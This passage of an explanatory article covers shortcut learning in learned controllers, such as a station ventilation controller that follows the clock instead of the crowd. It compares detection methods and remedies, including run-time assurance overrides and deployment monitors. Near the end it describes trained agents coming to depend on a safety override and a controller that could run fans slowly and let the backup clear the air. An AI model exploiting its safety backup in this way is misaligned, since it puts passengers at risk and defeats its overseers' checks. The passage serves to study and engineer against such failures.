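In hospital records, the time of day can contain information about a patient's health. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* (Kervezee, Dashti and colleagues, 2024) discusses a 2018 finding by Denis Agniel and others that when someone ordered a test can predict death better than the test's result.

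This is because hospitals do most routine testing at set times, often early in the morning, so a test at an unusual hour is more likely to mean that someone was worried about the patient. In the causal graph that Kervezee and colleagues propose, the patient's health is a confounder that affects both the time of the test and the outcome.

Suppose a hospital takes 1,000 routine blood samples at 5 a.m., and 2% of those patients later die. It takes another 20 samples at 11 p.m., and 20% of those patients later die. A program could use the collection time alone, and none of the blood results, to rate the second group as ten times as likely to die.

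This may not be a fault. The time of the order reflects a doctor's or nurse's judgement, which may draw on things that no blood test measures. Branwen similarly argues that ink marks and rulers in photographs, which some skin-lesion programs rely on, are informative as long as dermatologists keep marking and measuring the lesions that worry them.

The risk grows when a program starts to influence treatment. If the hospital moved its routine blood tests to 11 at night, a program that relied on the hour would rate hundreds of ordinary patients as in danger. The program could also make its own cue less reliable. If nurses ordered late tests in response to its alarms, a late test would no longer be an independent sign of their concern.

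*Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* measured how much the pattern of testing contributed to its model's predictions. Doctors test sicker patients more often, and the model still had partial access to that pattern.

### Clocks in building controllers

Heating and ventilation are closest to the station example, and many ordinary building systems follow a clock by design. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) describes a representative system that keeps rooms at 21°C or above from 7:00 to 22:00 and lets them cool to about 16°C overnight. The system treats the building as occupied throughout the daytime period, whether or not anyone is there.

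Few learned controllers have run in occupied buildings. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control*, Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues (2026) trained one in a simulator and then used it to heat a family house in Madrid from 24 March to 5 April 2026. Every half hour, it set the heat pump's water temperature and opened or closed the valves to each part of the floor. Its inputs included the hour, the day, the month, the weather, and the temperature and humidity in each zone, but not whether anyone was at home. The house stayed mostly within the comfort limits.

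The researchers also estimated how much each input influenced the controller, using SHAP, a method that divides a model's output among its inputs. They did this in the simulator, not in the house. The main influences were the indoor temperatures, the humidity, and the hour, month and day.

This doesn't prove that the controller had learned a shortcut. Underfloor heating responds slowly, so a good controller has to anticipate the afternoon sun and the cold of the night, and the hour is a reasonable guide to both. But the simulated house also had an occupancy schedule, so the controller could also have used the hour as a proxy for whether people were home. The SHAP scores don't distinguish between these uses.

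In this house, confusing the two would probably have done little harm. The reward depended on temperature and electricity use, not on whether anyone was home, so people affected it mainly through the heat and moisture they gave off. The controller also measured the room temperature and could correct for a wrong estimate. The same confusion would be more serious in a controller that supplied fresh air and had no carbon dioxide sensor.

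The humidity readings did cause a problem. People showered and left the bathroom door open, and the moisture spread to other rooms in a way the simulator hadn't included. Humidity, one of the controller's main inputs, therefore behaved differently in the house than in training. Manjavacas and colleagues had to add sudden bursts of moisture and their spread between rooms to the simulator.

An, Ding and Du (2024) tested building controllers in simulation in *Go Beyond Black-box Policies*. The listed inputs are the room temperature, four weather measurements and the number of people in the room, but not the time. They also converted each controller into a decision tree, so an engineer can check whether it ever uses the number of people.

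Leaving out the clock doesn't entirely remove the cue, because the weather measurements include solar radiation, which rises and falls with the time of day. The safety checks wouldn't necessarily detect a controller that used solar radiation to tell the time. They require the controller to set a target above the current temperature when the room is too cold and below it when the room is too warm, and to keep a comfortable room comfortable with a high enough probability, all of which a controller could do while ignoring the number of people.

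Neither team tested whether its controller followed the time of day instead of the people in the building. In a simulator, engineers could advance the clock by six hours while keeping everything else the same, then reset the clock and change only the number of people. In a real house, a public holiday provides a partial test, because the family may be home at an hour when the house is usually empty. The logs from that day would help distinguish the two explanations if someone had recorded who was home.

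## Tests of ways to detect a shortcut

Watching a controller may not reveal that it relies on a cue. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) added "hint pixels" to the top of the screen in Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders that showed the move an expert agent was most likely to make. One set of agents learned to copy the expert with these hints, while a control set saw random values in the same pixels. After three million frames of training, all the agents played at least as well as the human baseline, and the researchers couldn't tell the two sets apart by their play.

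Saliency maps did differ clearly between the two sets of agents in all three games, and the hint pixels stood out for the agents that had learned with useful hints.

To make such a map, a computer blurs a small area of the current frame, feeds the altered frame to the network, and measures how much the network's scores for the possible actions change. The saliency of that area is

*S* = ½ · Σ (score before − score after)²

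where the sum covers all the actions. Suppose a fan controller gives "fast" a score of 3 and "slow" a score of 1. If blurring the clock changes these to 1 and 2, the clock's saliency is ½ · (2² + 1²) = 2.5. If blurring a bench changes each score by 0.1, the bench's saliency is 0.01. The computer repeats this across the whole frame and colours each area by its result.

Greydanus and colleagues chose blurring because covering an area with a grey square adds edges and a new colour, which can also change the output. But blurring a small area hardly affects the overall lighting, so a controller that relied on the evening light might produce a blank map. Squaring the differences also hides their direction, so the map wouldn't show whether the clock was speeding up the fans or slowing them down.

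The researchers also showed 31 students videos of two Breakout agents, one from each set, and asked which had the more robust strategy. Only 35.5% correctly chose the control agent. After the students saw the same videos with saliency maps, 58.1% did. Some of the improvement may come from seeing the videos twice.

### Explanations drawn from saliency maps

The hint pixels were a favourable test because the researchers knew where to look and had control agents for comparison. They had neither advantage when they interpreted the map of an ordinary Pong agent. As the ball approached, the map showed little besides the agent's own paddle. They concluded that the agent was exploiting the game's determinism with a precise series of moves, but this is only a hypothesis. They could have tested it by changing the ball's path or the opponent's movements and seeing whether the agent adjusted.

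Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, surveyed 90 papers and found 46 claims that relied on saliency maps to interpret game-playing agents. Only three of those claims came with further experimental evidence. Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations themselves, using versions of Breakout and Amidar that let them change the state of the game.

In Breakout, a good player can knock a tunnel through the bricks so that the ball bounces around above them. The tunnel is often bright on saliency maps, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. When Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks sideways, the tunnel became dimmer on the maps in some positions and brighter in others. They did not measure where the agent sent the ball, so the agent may still have aimed at the moved tunnels.

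In saliency maps of an agent playing the maze game Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. One explanation was that the agent used the score to keep its place in a memorized route, much as a Sonic agent could use the timer. The researchers held the displayed score fixed, made it count down from 3,000, reset it to zero at intervals, or replaced it with random numbers. These changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, so the score did affect its play. But the score stayed about equally salient throughout, and changes in its saliency correlated only weakly with changes in reward (0.04 to 0.27). The maps were therefore useful for finding a real dependence on the score, but not for measuring how much it mattered.

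The third explanation, that the Amidar agent watched for nearby enemies, was based on how enemies seemed to become more salient as they approached. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed no consistent relation between distance and saliency, and moving the enemies closer or further away had almost no effect.

Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to suggest explanations, not to confirm them. Michaud and colleagues used them this way on the learned reward function for the small grid. A map showed that the function depended mainly on the picture after each move, although the true rule also depended on the picture before the move. This result led them to test the function on the hand-made pictures with missing and extra goals, which revealed the fault.

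Saliency maps can also give plausible interpretations of networks that still have their random starting weights, according to work cited in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026). Engineers can check for this by making the same map for an untrained copy of the controller. If the clock is bright on that map too, its brightness on the original may have little to do with what the controller learned.

### When the engineer doesn't know the cue

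The station's engineers would have to find a cue that they didn't suspect. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested explanation methods in this situation. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in one class of X-rays or dog photographs. They judged the explanations against an intervention test, in which they added the cue to pictures that the network had put in other classes. They counted the network as reliant on the cue if more than 85% of these pictures moved to the cue's class, and as normal if fewer than 10% did.

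When the researchers knew what to look for, saliency maps could confirm that a network relied on the tag or the stripes, but they did poorly with the blurred background. They also gave false alarms, highlighting the tag even for networks that didn't rely on it. Another method, TCAV, measures how sensitive a network's output is to a concept that the user defines with examples. It gave fewer false alarms, but the user has to think of the concept first.

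The researchers then asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They told only some participants that the classifier might rely on an irrelevant cue. The table gives the median answers.

| Explanation shown | Normal network, not warned | Reliant network, not warned | Normal network, warned | Reliant network, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
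| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Saliency map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People who saw saliency maps or TCAV scores without a warning became less favourable to the network that relied on the shortcut, but only as far as the middle of the scale. The median rating fell below the midpoint of 3 only among people who were warned and used TCAV.

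*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to score explanation methods when the cue is unknown, and argues more optimistically that some of them may be effective. But an engineer using a method that scores well might still miss the cue.

Newer tests give mixed results. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) describes an automated search for sounds that recur in the explanations of a network's decisions. The researchers planted five correlations in their recordings, and the networks learned four of them as shortcuts. The search gave no false alarms and clearly identified three of the four shortcuts, but it described the fourth, wind, only as a continuous sound.

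Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested tools for looking inside language models in *Pando*. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten listed facts. Each model followed a hidden rule that used between one and four of the facts. A separate AI system saw ten of each model's decisions, usually with the output of one tool, and had to predict that model's other decisions.

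| Information besides the ten decisions | Accuracy of predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 75.0% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% |
| Gradients | 77.9% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% |

These figures are for models that were not trained to explain themselves. Gradients measure how much a small change in each fact would alter the decision, and relevance patching refines this method. A sparse autoencoder splits a network's internal activity into many separate features, and circuit tracing follows how such features affect one another. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit, so the tools that helped were the ones closest to an intervention test.

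Asking the models for their reasons helped only when the reasons were true. Accuracy was 81.8% when the researchers had trained the models to state their real rule, and 73.1% when they had trained them to state a false one. An AI agent then spent about 25 hours trying 78 variations on the tools, and improved on relevance patching by only one or two percentage points.

The models in *Pando* are small, and their hidden rules are not shortcuts that arose in ordinary training. The test also used randomly chosen decisions, whereas engineers testing a station controller can choose situations to separate inputs that normally change together.

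### An intervention test for the ventilation controller

A full intervention test of the station's controller could follow these steps:

1. List everything the controller receives. Include time stamps from the software and the controller's own earlier commands, as well as the cameras and sensors.
2. Choose a starting situation and record the fan speed. Keep the crowd fixed, set the clock to a different hour, and record the fan speed again. Then stop the clock and wait, because a controller with a memory may not react at once.
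3. Put the clock right, change the size of the crowd, and record the fan speed.
4. Do the same for the other inputs, and repeat the whole procedure from different starting situations.

The effect of the clock is the fan speed after the change minus the fan speed before it.

These results are for the controller from the theory section with weights (0.2, 0.6). Its cue *v* is three times the usual crowd at the hour shown on the clock.

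| Crowd | Command, clock at a busy hour (*v* = 30) | Command, clock at a quiet hour (*v* = 6) | Correct command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 5.6 | 20 |
| 2 | 18.4 | 4 | 4 |

The controller gives the right command whenever the clock matches the crowd. Changing only the clock alters the command by 14.4, although it should have no effect. Changing only the crowd alters the command by 1.6 instead of the correct 16.

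Engineers need to test a controller from several starting situations, because changing one input at a time from a single situation can miss inputs that the controller uses. Suppose another controller estimates the crowd from the cameras and from the clock, and sets the fans by the larger estimate. With a crowd of 10 at a busy hour, setting the clock to a quiet hour doesn't change the fan speed, because the cameras still show 10 people. Reducing the crowd to 2 while the clock stays at the busy hour doesn't change it either, because the estimate from the clock is still 10. An engineer who stopped there would conclude that neither input mattered. With a crowd of 2 at a quiet hour, raising either estimate to 10 speeds up the fans.

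Ten inputs with two settings each have 1,024 combinations. Testing them all is easy in a simulator but impractical on a physical platform. Engineers could instead test the 45 pairs of inputs, but they might miss a rule that depends on three inputs at once.

### Unlisted cues and unrealistic pictures

Releasing carbon dioxide on a quiet afternoon or changing the crowd in step 3 can reveal the fault even if nobody suspects the clock. The engineers need other methods to identify the cue. *UNMASK*, for example, first searches the training data for attributes that correlate with the label, then tests which of them affect the trained network.

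Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe another method, SpRAy, which makes a saliency map for every example and groups the maps by similarity. Each group may correspond to a different way of reaching a decision. In a set of handwritten zeros, half of them coloured red, the maps formed one group for zeros that the network recognised by colour and another for those it recognised by shape. In their harder tests, SpRAy struggled with complex features and with cases where very few examples broke the correlation. A controller that always follows the clock might produce only one group, so someone would still have to look at the maps and notice the clock.

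Altering pictures can also cause problems. Atrey and colleagues distinguish changes to the pixels alone, such as a blur, from changes to the situation the pixels show. A controller may react to a blurred clock because it has never seen one. A changed situation looks more natural, but the change can affect more than the engineers intended. For example, if they stop the clock by cutting the power to that wall, the lights may go out too.

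Engineers can edit recorded video to change only the time shown on the clock. They should also make a control version in which they erase the digits and put the same ones back. If the fan speed changes in both versions, the controller is reacting to traces of the editing.

*Predictive Red Teaming* (2025) describes a way to test robots without running them. The researchers edited the surroundings in recorded images, then predicted how much worse the robot would do from how unusual the edited images were to its policy. More than 500 trials showed that the method could identify the changes that mattered most and estimate their effects. But some edits looked unrealistic, and the method can't test anything the cameras don't show. For instance, adding people to a station video wouldn't show the extra carbon dioxide from a larger crowd.

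Intervention tests are safest on a copy of the controller that isn't connected to the fans. The copy can receive edited video while the existing system ventilates the station. If the engineers must test the live system, they can wait until the platform is almost empty and then set the clock to a busy hour, because the worst result is wasted electricity. They should use the copy to test a full platform with the clock at a quiet hour.

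Another option is to monitor the controller during normal operation. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, describes monitors that detect inconsistent actions and a lack of progress on the task. A controller that follows a clock can act very consistently, so an inconsistency monitor could miss it. A progress monitor could detect that the air was getting worse, but only after the failure had begun.

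### The worst-group gap

An intervention test measures how much a cue changes the controller's actions. The worst-group gap measures how much higher the controller's error is under some conditions than on average. To calculate it, engineers group the test data by correct action and cue, find the error in each group, and subtract the average error from the highest group error.

Suppose the engineers have 1,000 test records from the station and count a fan speed as an error if it is seriously wrong. One controller sets the speed by the time of day, while the other sets it by the size of the crowd but makes an error 2% of the time, whatever the conditions.

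| Platform | Clock | Records | Errors, following the clock | Errors, following the crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | busy hour | 300 | 0% | 2% |
| Nearly empty | quiet hour | 680 | 0% | 2% |
| Full | quiet hour | 15 | 100% | 2% |
| Nearly empty | busy hour | 5 | 100% | 2% |
| All records | | 1,000 | 2% | 2% |

Both controllers have an average error of 2%, but the gap is 98 percentage points for the controller that follows the clock and zero for the other.

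The smallest groups may contain too few records to estimate the error rate reliably. If a controller made no errors in the five records from an empty platform at a busy hour, its true error rate there could still be as high as 45%, using the same 95% bound as for the long trial. Delzer and Bender found that such shortages made choosing and tuning models unreliable. They also point out that engineers rarely have the labels needed to form the groups, because someone has to know the cue and record it for each example.

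A large gap doesn't prove that the cue caused the errors. The cameras might work badly at night, when most cases of a full platform at a quiet hour occur. Similarly, *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) points out that when an automated search finds a group with many errors, those errors may come from one cue, from several, or from a lack of the evidence that the task requires.

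The gap can also be small when a controller does use a cue. In the tool-use study, one marker caused many pointless searches but hardly affected the answers.

### Tracing failures to demonstrations

If a controller has already failed, engineers can look for the training examples that led to the failure. In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) did this for a robot arm that had to take a book from a shelf. The arm was supposed to pull the book horizontally, or vertically if another book lay on top of it. The demonstrations contained equal numbers of both movements, but most of the horizontal pulls were in front of a white background.

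In the test, the background was always white. The robot succeeded in only 11 of 25 attempts. It often failed because it pulled horizontally and the book on top fell.

An earlier method, Demo-SCORE, trains classifiers to distinguish scenes in successful attempts from scenes in failed ones, then discards the demonstrations that look like failures. It flagged the stacked book, which was correlated with failure but didn't cause it. It couldn't flag the white background, because that appeared in successes and failures alike. Discarding the demonstrations with stacked books would remove the examples from which the robot could learn the vertical pull.

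CUPID uses influence functions, which estimate how a trained model would change if one training example counted for slightly more or less. This avoids retraining the model without each example in turn, which would take far too long for a large model.

For example, suppose a fan controller has one weight, the fan speed per passenger, and four demonstrations imply values of 2, 2, 2 and 6. Training by least squares gives the average, 3. The last demonstration pulls the weight up in proportion to its distance from the average, 6 − 3 = 3. It makes up a quarter of the data, so the influence function estimates that removing it would lower the weight by 3/4, to 2.25. Retraining without it would give 2. The estimate gets the direction right but understates the drop, because it assumes that the effect of a small change in an example's importance can be scaled up to removing the example entirely.

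In a network with many weights, the calculation also accounts for how the weights affect one another. For each action the robot takes in a test run, CUPID uses this calculation to estimate how much each demonstration made that action more likely. It adds these amounts to the demonstration's score if the run succeeded and subtracts them if it failed.

In the bookshelf task, the low-scoring demonstrations were horizontal pulls in front of a white background. After the researchers removed such demonstrations and retrained the robot, it succeeded in 84% of attempts. The test used only a white background, so it doesn't show how the robot would do with other colours. The method also relied on exceptions to the link between background colour and pull direction. If every horizontal pull had been in front of a white background and every vertical pull in front of another colour, no selection of demonstrations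 could have separated the two.

CUPID can work even when the robot never succeeds. In another task, a robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle, and the researchers redistributed the weight inside the bin, a change the robot couldn't see. Sliding the bin no longer worked, and the robot failed every time. Demo-SCORE couldn't run because it needs examples of success. CUPID traced the failures to the sliding demonstrations. After retraining, the robot picked up the bin more often and succeeded in 84% to 88% of attempts.

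The calculation takes about as much computation as training the policy, and the scores are less reliable when there are few test runs. In simulated tasks, the ranking of demonstrations settled after 25 to 100 runs. The result is a list of demonstrations, so someone still has to work out what they have in common. If a station controller had a perfect record, CUPID would have no failures to trace, and the successful runs would raise the scores of the demonstrations from which the controller learned to follow the clock.

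### Comparing the methods

*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* proposes a test for any explanation of what a network does: it should predict how the network behaves when other possible shortcuts stop working. An engineer who believes the station controller counts people should predict that the fans will run fast when the platform is full and the clock reads 2:30, and then check. The methods differ in how much they help form such a prediction and how directly they test it.

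| Method | What it needs | What it finds | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | the network and some pictures | areas that affect the output | cues spread across the picture; the effect on behaviour |
| Grouped saliency maps | maps of many examples and someone to interpret them | different ways of reaching a decision | complex cues; rare exceptions |
| TCAV | examples of a suspected cue | sensitivity to that cue | cues that nobody suggests; subtle cues such as blur |
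| Intervention test | control over the inputs, or realistic edits | the effect of each input on the action | the identity of unlisted cues; rules that appear only in untested combinations |
| Worst-group gap | labelled examples in which the cue and the right action disagree | conditions with many errors | the cause of the errors; cues that don't affect the score |
| Influence functions | the network, its training data and test runs that include failures | demonstrations that led to failures | shortcuts that haven't yet caused a failure |

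## Trials of remedies

Engineers who find a shortcut can remove the cue, change the training data, or keep the controller and guard against its failures. Most trials of these remedies measure how well the controller performs in new conditions. Fewer test whether it still uses the cue, although its performance can improve for other reasons, such as more training data.

### Searching for the right inputs

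One remedy is to find out which inputs the expert used and build a controller that receives only those. With *n* inputs there are 2ⁿ possible subsets, too many to train a controller for each. De Haan and colleagues instead train one network that covers every subset. For each training example, they keep a random subset of the inputs, set the others to zero, and give the network a list of which inputs were kept. The network learns to predict the expert's action from the remaining inputs. Engineers can then get the policy for any subset by choosing which inputs to keep.

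The demonstrations can't show which subset is right, so a second stage collects new evidence. One version runs the policies and compares their rewards:

1. Pick a subset at random, run its policy for one episode, and record the total reward.
2. Fit a linear regression that gives each input a weight, according to how much the reward rises when the policy receives that input.
3. Pick the next subset, favouring inputs with high weights, and repeat.
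4. At the end, keep the inputs with positive weights.

Suppose the station's engineers try this on four nights with late football matches. The policy scores 95 with the crowd count alone, 40 with the clock alone, 60 with both and 10 with neither. The average score is 77.5 with the count and 25 without it, so the count gets a weight of 52.5. The average is 50 with the clock and 52.5 without it, so the clock gets a weight of −2.5 and the procedure drops it. With 30 inputs, the regression estimates about 30 weights instead of comparing a billion subsets.

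On ordinary days, policies that use the count, the clock or both would all score well, so the engineers would learn little. De Haan and colleagues' tasks avoided this difficulty because the cue was the previous action. A running policy produces that action itself, so a policy that copies it soon goes wrong. The fans don't affect the clock, so the station's engineers would have to wait for a match or change the clock themselves to tell the policies apart.

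In the other version, engineers ask the expert about the situations where the policies disagree most, and favour the subsets whose policies match the answers. The standard way to use an expert is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". Engineers train a clone, let it act, ask the expert what to do in the situations it reaches, add the answers to the training data, and retrain. In the brake-light example, the clone would drive toward a pedestrian with the light off and the expert would answer "brake". Enough such records break the link between the light and braking, but many of the questions asked in DAgger don't help to separate the possible causes.

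On MountainCar and Hopper, running the policies for tens of episodes brought the reward close to that of a controller trained without the cue. GAIL needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well on Hopper. Querying an expert closed part of the gap after a few queries (20 in one MountainCar test), while DAgger needed hundreds on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach similar rewards. De Haan and colleagues tested reliance on the cue as well as performance, and confirmed that both the policy-running and expert-query versions had selected the true causes in these two tasks.

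They compared their method with input dropout, which hides random inputs during training but uses all of them afterwards. Dropout discourages a network from depending on any single input, but it doesn't identify which inputs to ignore. It helped on MountainCar and Hopper, though less than choosing a subset of inputs did. Qi and colleagues found that dropout hardly changed the rewards of clones that received the previous action, but their clones did badly even without that cue, so the result is weak evidence about dropout.

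The search works only if each input represents one thing. In a picture, the ball and the planted number are both patterns spread over many pixels. For the Atari games, de Haan and colleagues therefore trained another network to compress each picture into 30 or 50 numbers that, ideally, varied independently. The compression lowered the reward somewhat. Searching by running the policies then did as well on Pong and UpNDown as a controller with compressed pictures and no cue, and it improved the results on Enduro. Dropout helped only on UpNDown. Querying the expert didn't work on the games, perhaps because agreeing with the expert is an imperfect guide to the reward.

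One experiment tested how much it matters to keep the inputs separate by mixing MountainCar's position, speed and previous action so that each input contained some of all three. Rewards in this task are negative, and closer to zero is better. After 30 episodes, the reward was −145 with mixed inputs and −137 with separate ones. After 20 expert queries, it was −165 with mixed inputs and −140 with separate ones. In the station, if one input combined the clock with part of the information about the crowd, dropping that input would lose that information too.

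Qi and colleagues left the policy unchanged and tested its proposed actions in a simulator. At each step, a GAIL policy proposed 2 to 20 actions, the simulator ran each one forward 10 to 50 steps, and the robot took the one with the best estimated result. When the policy's input included the previous action as a cue, this method nearly tripled GAIL's average reward on Hopper (to 1,717) and HalfCheetah (to 3,890), and nearly doubled it on Walker2d (to 3,891). It also raised rewards when there was no cue, so countering the shortcut may account for only part of the gain. The policy still used the cue, and the method needs a good simulator and time to run it.

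### Removing the input

Engineers who already suspect an input can disconnect it. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025) did this with a robot's measurements of its own position in *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* They trained π0 to put a pen in a holder, using 300 demonstrations at a table 80 cm high, and then changed the table's height. The table of results gives the number of successes in 30 attempts.

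| Version | 72 cm | 80 cm | 90 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| With position input | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Position input corrected by hand for table height | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Random noise added to the height input in training | 24 | 30 | 11 |
| Position input removed | 30 | 30 | 17 |
| Position input removed, two wide-angle wrist cameras | 30 | 30 | 29 |

In the intervention test in the second row, changing only the position input restored every success, so the robot had been relying on that input and not on where the table was. This test makes the trial stronger than one that reports only success rates. Across the pick-and-place tasks, removing the position input raised average success at new heights from 0% to 85%.

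Position is also useful information, and the robot could do without it only because its cameras supplied the missing information. With just an overhead camera and no position input, it succeeded in 21.7% of attempts at new heights. The robot also had to output movements relative to its hand's current position. When Zhao and colleagues had it output absolute positions instead, it failed every attempt at new heights.

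The overhead camera caused a similar problem. When the table was 100 cm high, the robot always failed with that camera and always succeeded without it. But a robot that relies on vision alone may need more training after the background changes, and the idle arm of two-armed robots sometimes moved unexpectedly.

Disconnecting the station's clock has a drawback if the people-counter is noisy, because the controller can no longer use the timetable to correct the count or to start the fans shortly before a rush. The controller may also still infer the rough time from evening light on the platform. Removing a cue works best when engineers know everywhere it appears and the other inputs are good enough, as with the correction module that did better without the base model's action.

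### Breaking the correlation in the data

If the cue carries useful information, engineers can keep it but add records in which it disagrees with the causal variable. Even a few may have a large effect. Suppose the crowd size varies with a standard deviation of 10 people, the count has a typical error of 1, and the clock predicts the crowd size exactly. Least squares then puts all the weight on the clock. Replacing the clock reading in 2% of records with one from a randomly chosen record moves about 80% of the weight to the count, and replacing it in 10% moves about 95%. Gradient descent may take a long time to reach these final weights.

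Training data has to vary across the conditions that the controller will meet. When Zhao and colleagues kept the position input but collected demonstrations at ten table heights from 75 to 84 cm, the robot succeeded in only 11.7% of attempts at 72 and 90 cm, which were outside that range. The success rate was 63.3% when they added random noise to the height input and 98.3% when they removed the input. All three versions had the wide-angle cameras.

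Collecting varied demonstrations is expensive, so Tong and colleagues generated some from existing ones. They edited the first frame of a recording to change its background or lighting, and a video model applied the new look to the remaining frames while following the outlines of the original movement. The robot's recorded actions stayed the same, so the background no longer correlated with them. The table gives success rates for two types of robot policy, π0 and Diffusion Policy, over 20 attempts at picking up a toy.

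| Scene | π0, real data | π0, with synthetic data | Diffusion Policy, real data | Diffusion Policy, with synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 40% | 70% | 55% | 70% |
| New lighting | 35% | 70% | 0% | 75% |
| Extra objects | 30% | 65% | 0% | 70% |
| New background | 5% | 85% | 0% | 85% |
| New table texture | 5% | 85% | 0% | 85% |

The gains are large, but the trial measured only success. It did not include tests where the background and the toy's position conflicted, which would have shown which one the robot followed. Success also rose in the familiar scene, so some of the improvement probably came from more training data.

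Tong and colleagues warn that too much synthetic data can make training unstable. In a replay evaluation of cloth folding, the average squared error in altered scenes fell from 0.0700 to 0.0010 when they used equal amounts of real and synthetic data. It rose to 0.0242 with three times as much synthetic data as real, but fell back to 0.0015 with four times as much. A general limit on synthetic data wouldn't explain the second fall, so the spike may have been chance. They choose the mixture before training by measuring how consistent the pictures' features are, and this consistency did fall sharply at the three-to-one ratio.

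Engineers who train a controller in a simulator can vary the simulator. Boitel and Zhang (2026), in *Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning*, did this for a heating controller that adjusts a thermostat. At the start of each episode, the simulator drew new values for 25 properties of the building and its equipment, such as the insulation and the heat pump. The controller didn't receive these values, but it could use its memory to infer how the building behaved.

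The trial compared the randomized controller with a similar one trained on a single building zone, using a penalty that combined energy use, discomfort and overworked equipment. In an altered zone with different properties, the randomized controller's penalty was 51.4% lower. In the original zone it was 8.7% higher, a drawback of preparing the controller for other buildings. Its penalty in the altered zone was also 46.6% higher than that of a planning controller with an exact model of that zone.

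This trial doesn't show whether randomization prevents a clock shortcut. The controller received both the time and the occupancy, and the reward allowed the temperature to drift when few people were there. The 25 properties described the building and its equipment, not people's schedules, so the hour could still predict occupancy well throughout training. Boitel and Zhang measured only cost, in simulation, and didn't change the clock and the occupancy separately. A simulator for the station would likewise have to randomize the clock or the timetable, because varying the platform's size and the fans' power wouldn't remove the shortcut.

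Engineers can also delete demonstrations that teach the wrong rule, as in the bookshelf task, or train the network to remove the cue from its image features, as in the study that set visual cues against instructions.

### Asking people what matters

A person demonstrating a task to a robot usually knows which objects matter, and Dai and colleagues use that knowledge in *CIVIL*. The person sticks small markers on important objects and names others aloud while guiding the robot. Software finds these objects in the recorded images and blacks out everything else. The robot learns its task from the masked images and learns to estimate the markers' positions. A second network then learns to extract the same features from the unmasked images, so the robot needs no markers or spoken hints when it works alone.

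Masking has an advantage over an intervention test when an engineer doesn't suspect the clock, because marking the crowd excludes the clock anyway. But the second network learns from full pictures, and if the clock always matches the crowd in them, the network could use the clock to estimate the crowd, which would bring back the shortcut. Dai and colleagues can reduce this risk with extra pictures of varied scenes, which need labels for the important objects but no demonstrated actions.

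*CIVIL* tested its method on a real robot arm with planted cues. In one task, a tomato can always stood nearby when the robot had to stir vegetables, and a sauce bottle when it had to scoop meat. In another, a yellow cup always stood behind the button that the robot had to press. The tests broke these links, and the method did better than both comparison methods on all four tasks. Some tests also moved the target to a new place, so the overall success rates reflect both reliance on the cue and the ability to handle new positions.

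Ten people then taught the robot to put a cup under a coffee machine. In five minutes per method, including the time to place markers, they gave about 9 demonstrations with the extra information or 11 without it. Robots trained on the pooled demonstrations succeeded more than 77% of the time with *CIVIL* and about 40% with behaviour cloning. The other objects were placed at random in training as well as in testing, so this part of the study measured average performance. Much of the gain came from picking up the cup, which the robot failed to do in 15% of tests with *CIVIL* and 48% with cloning.

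Eight of the ten participants had worked with robots before, so the method may be harder for beginners. Dai and colleagues also note that people may forget an important object or name an irrelevant one. For example, a station operator who had always glanced at the clock might well name it as relevant.

### An independent override

Even after a repair, the controller may rely on another cue that nobody has found. Engineers can limit the harm with a separate carbon dioxide sensor that overrides the controller and sets the fans to full speed when the level gets too high. This is a form of run-time assurance, in which a monitor checks a controller and a simpler backup takes over when necessary.

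The backup must take over early enough to prevent harm. If carbon dioxide can rise by 50 parts per million a minute and the fans need four minutes to take full effect, the backup has to act at least 200 parts per million below the dangerous level. It also needs its own sensor and wiring, and its rule shouldn't come from the controller's training records, or both could fail together.

An override of this kind would have saved the passengers in Watts's story, but it wouldn't have changed what the controller had learned. The fans would still run fast on an empty platform whenever the clock showed a busy hour, because the override only responds to bad air. If the new sensor failed, the passengers' safety would again depend on the clock.

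A controller can also come to depend on an override that is active during training. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 agents in simulation, with and without overrides. In the docking tasks, a spacecraft had to approach another without going too fast, and the override enforced a speed limit that fell as the two got closer. The table gives average success rates for agents trained with one type of override. Some of these agents lost reward each time the override intervened.

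| Task | Penalty for using the override | Success, override on | Success, override off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | no | 100% | 100% |
| Balancing a pendulum | yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in two dimensions | no | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | no | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | yes | 89% | 92% |

Dependence varied with the random seed as well as the task. Hamilton and colleagues found that a penalty made it less likely but didn't always prevent it. A station controller that is penalized for using electricity but not for overrides could learn to run the fans slowly and rely on the backup to clear the air.

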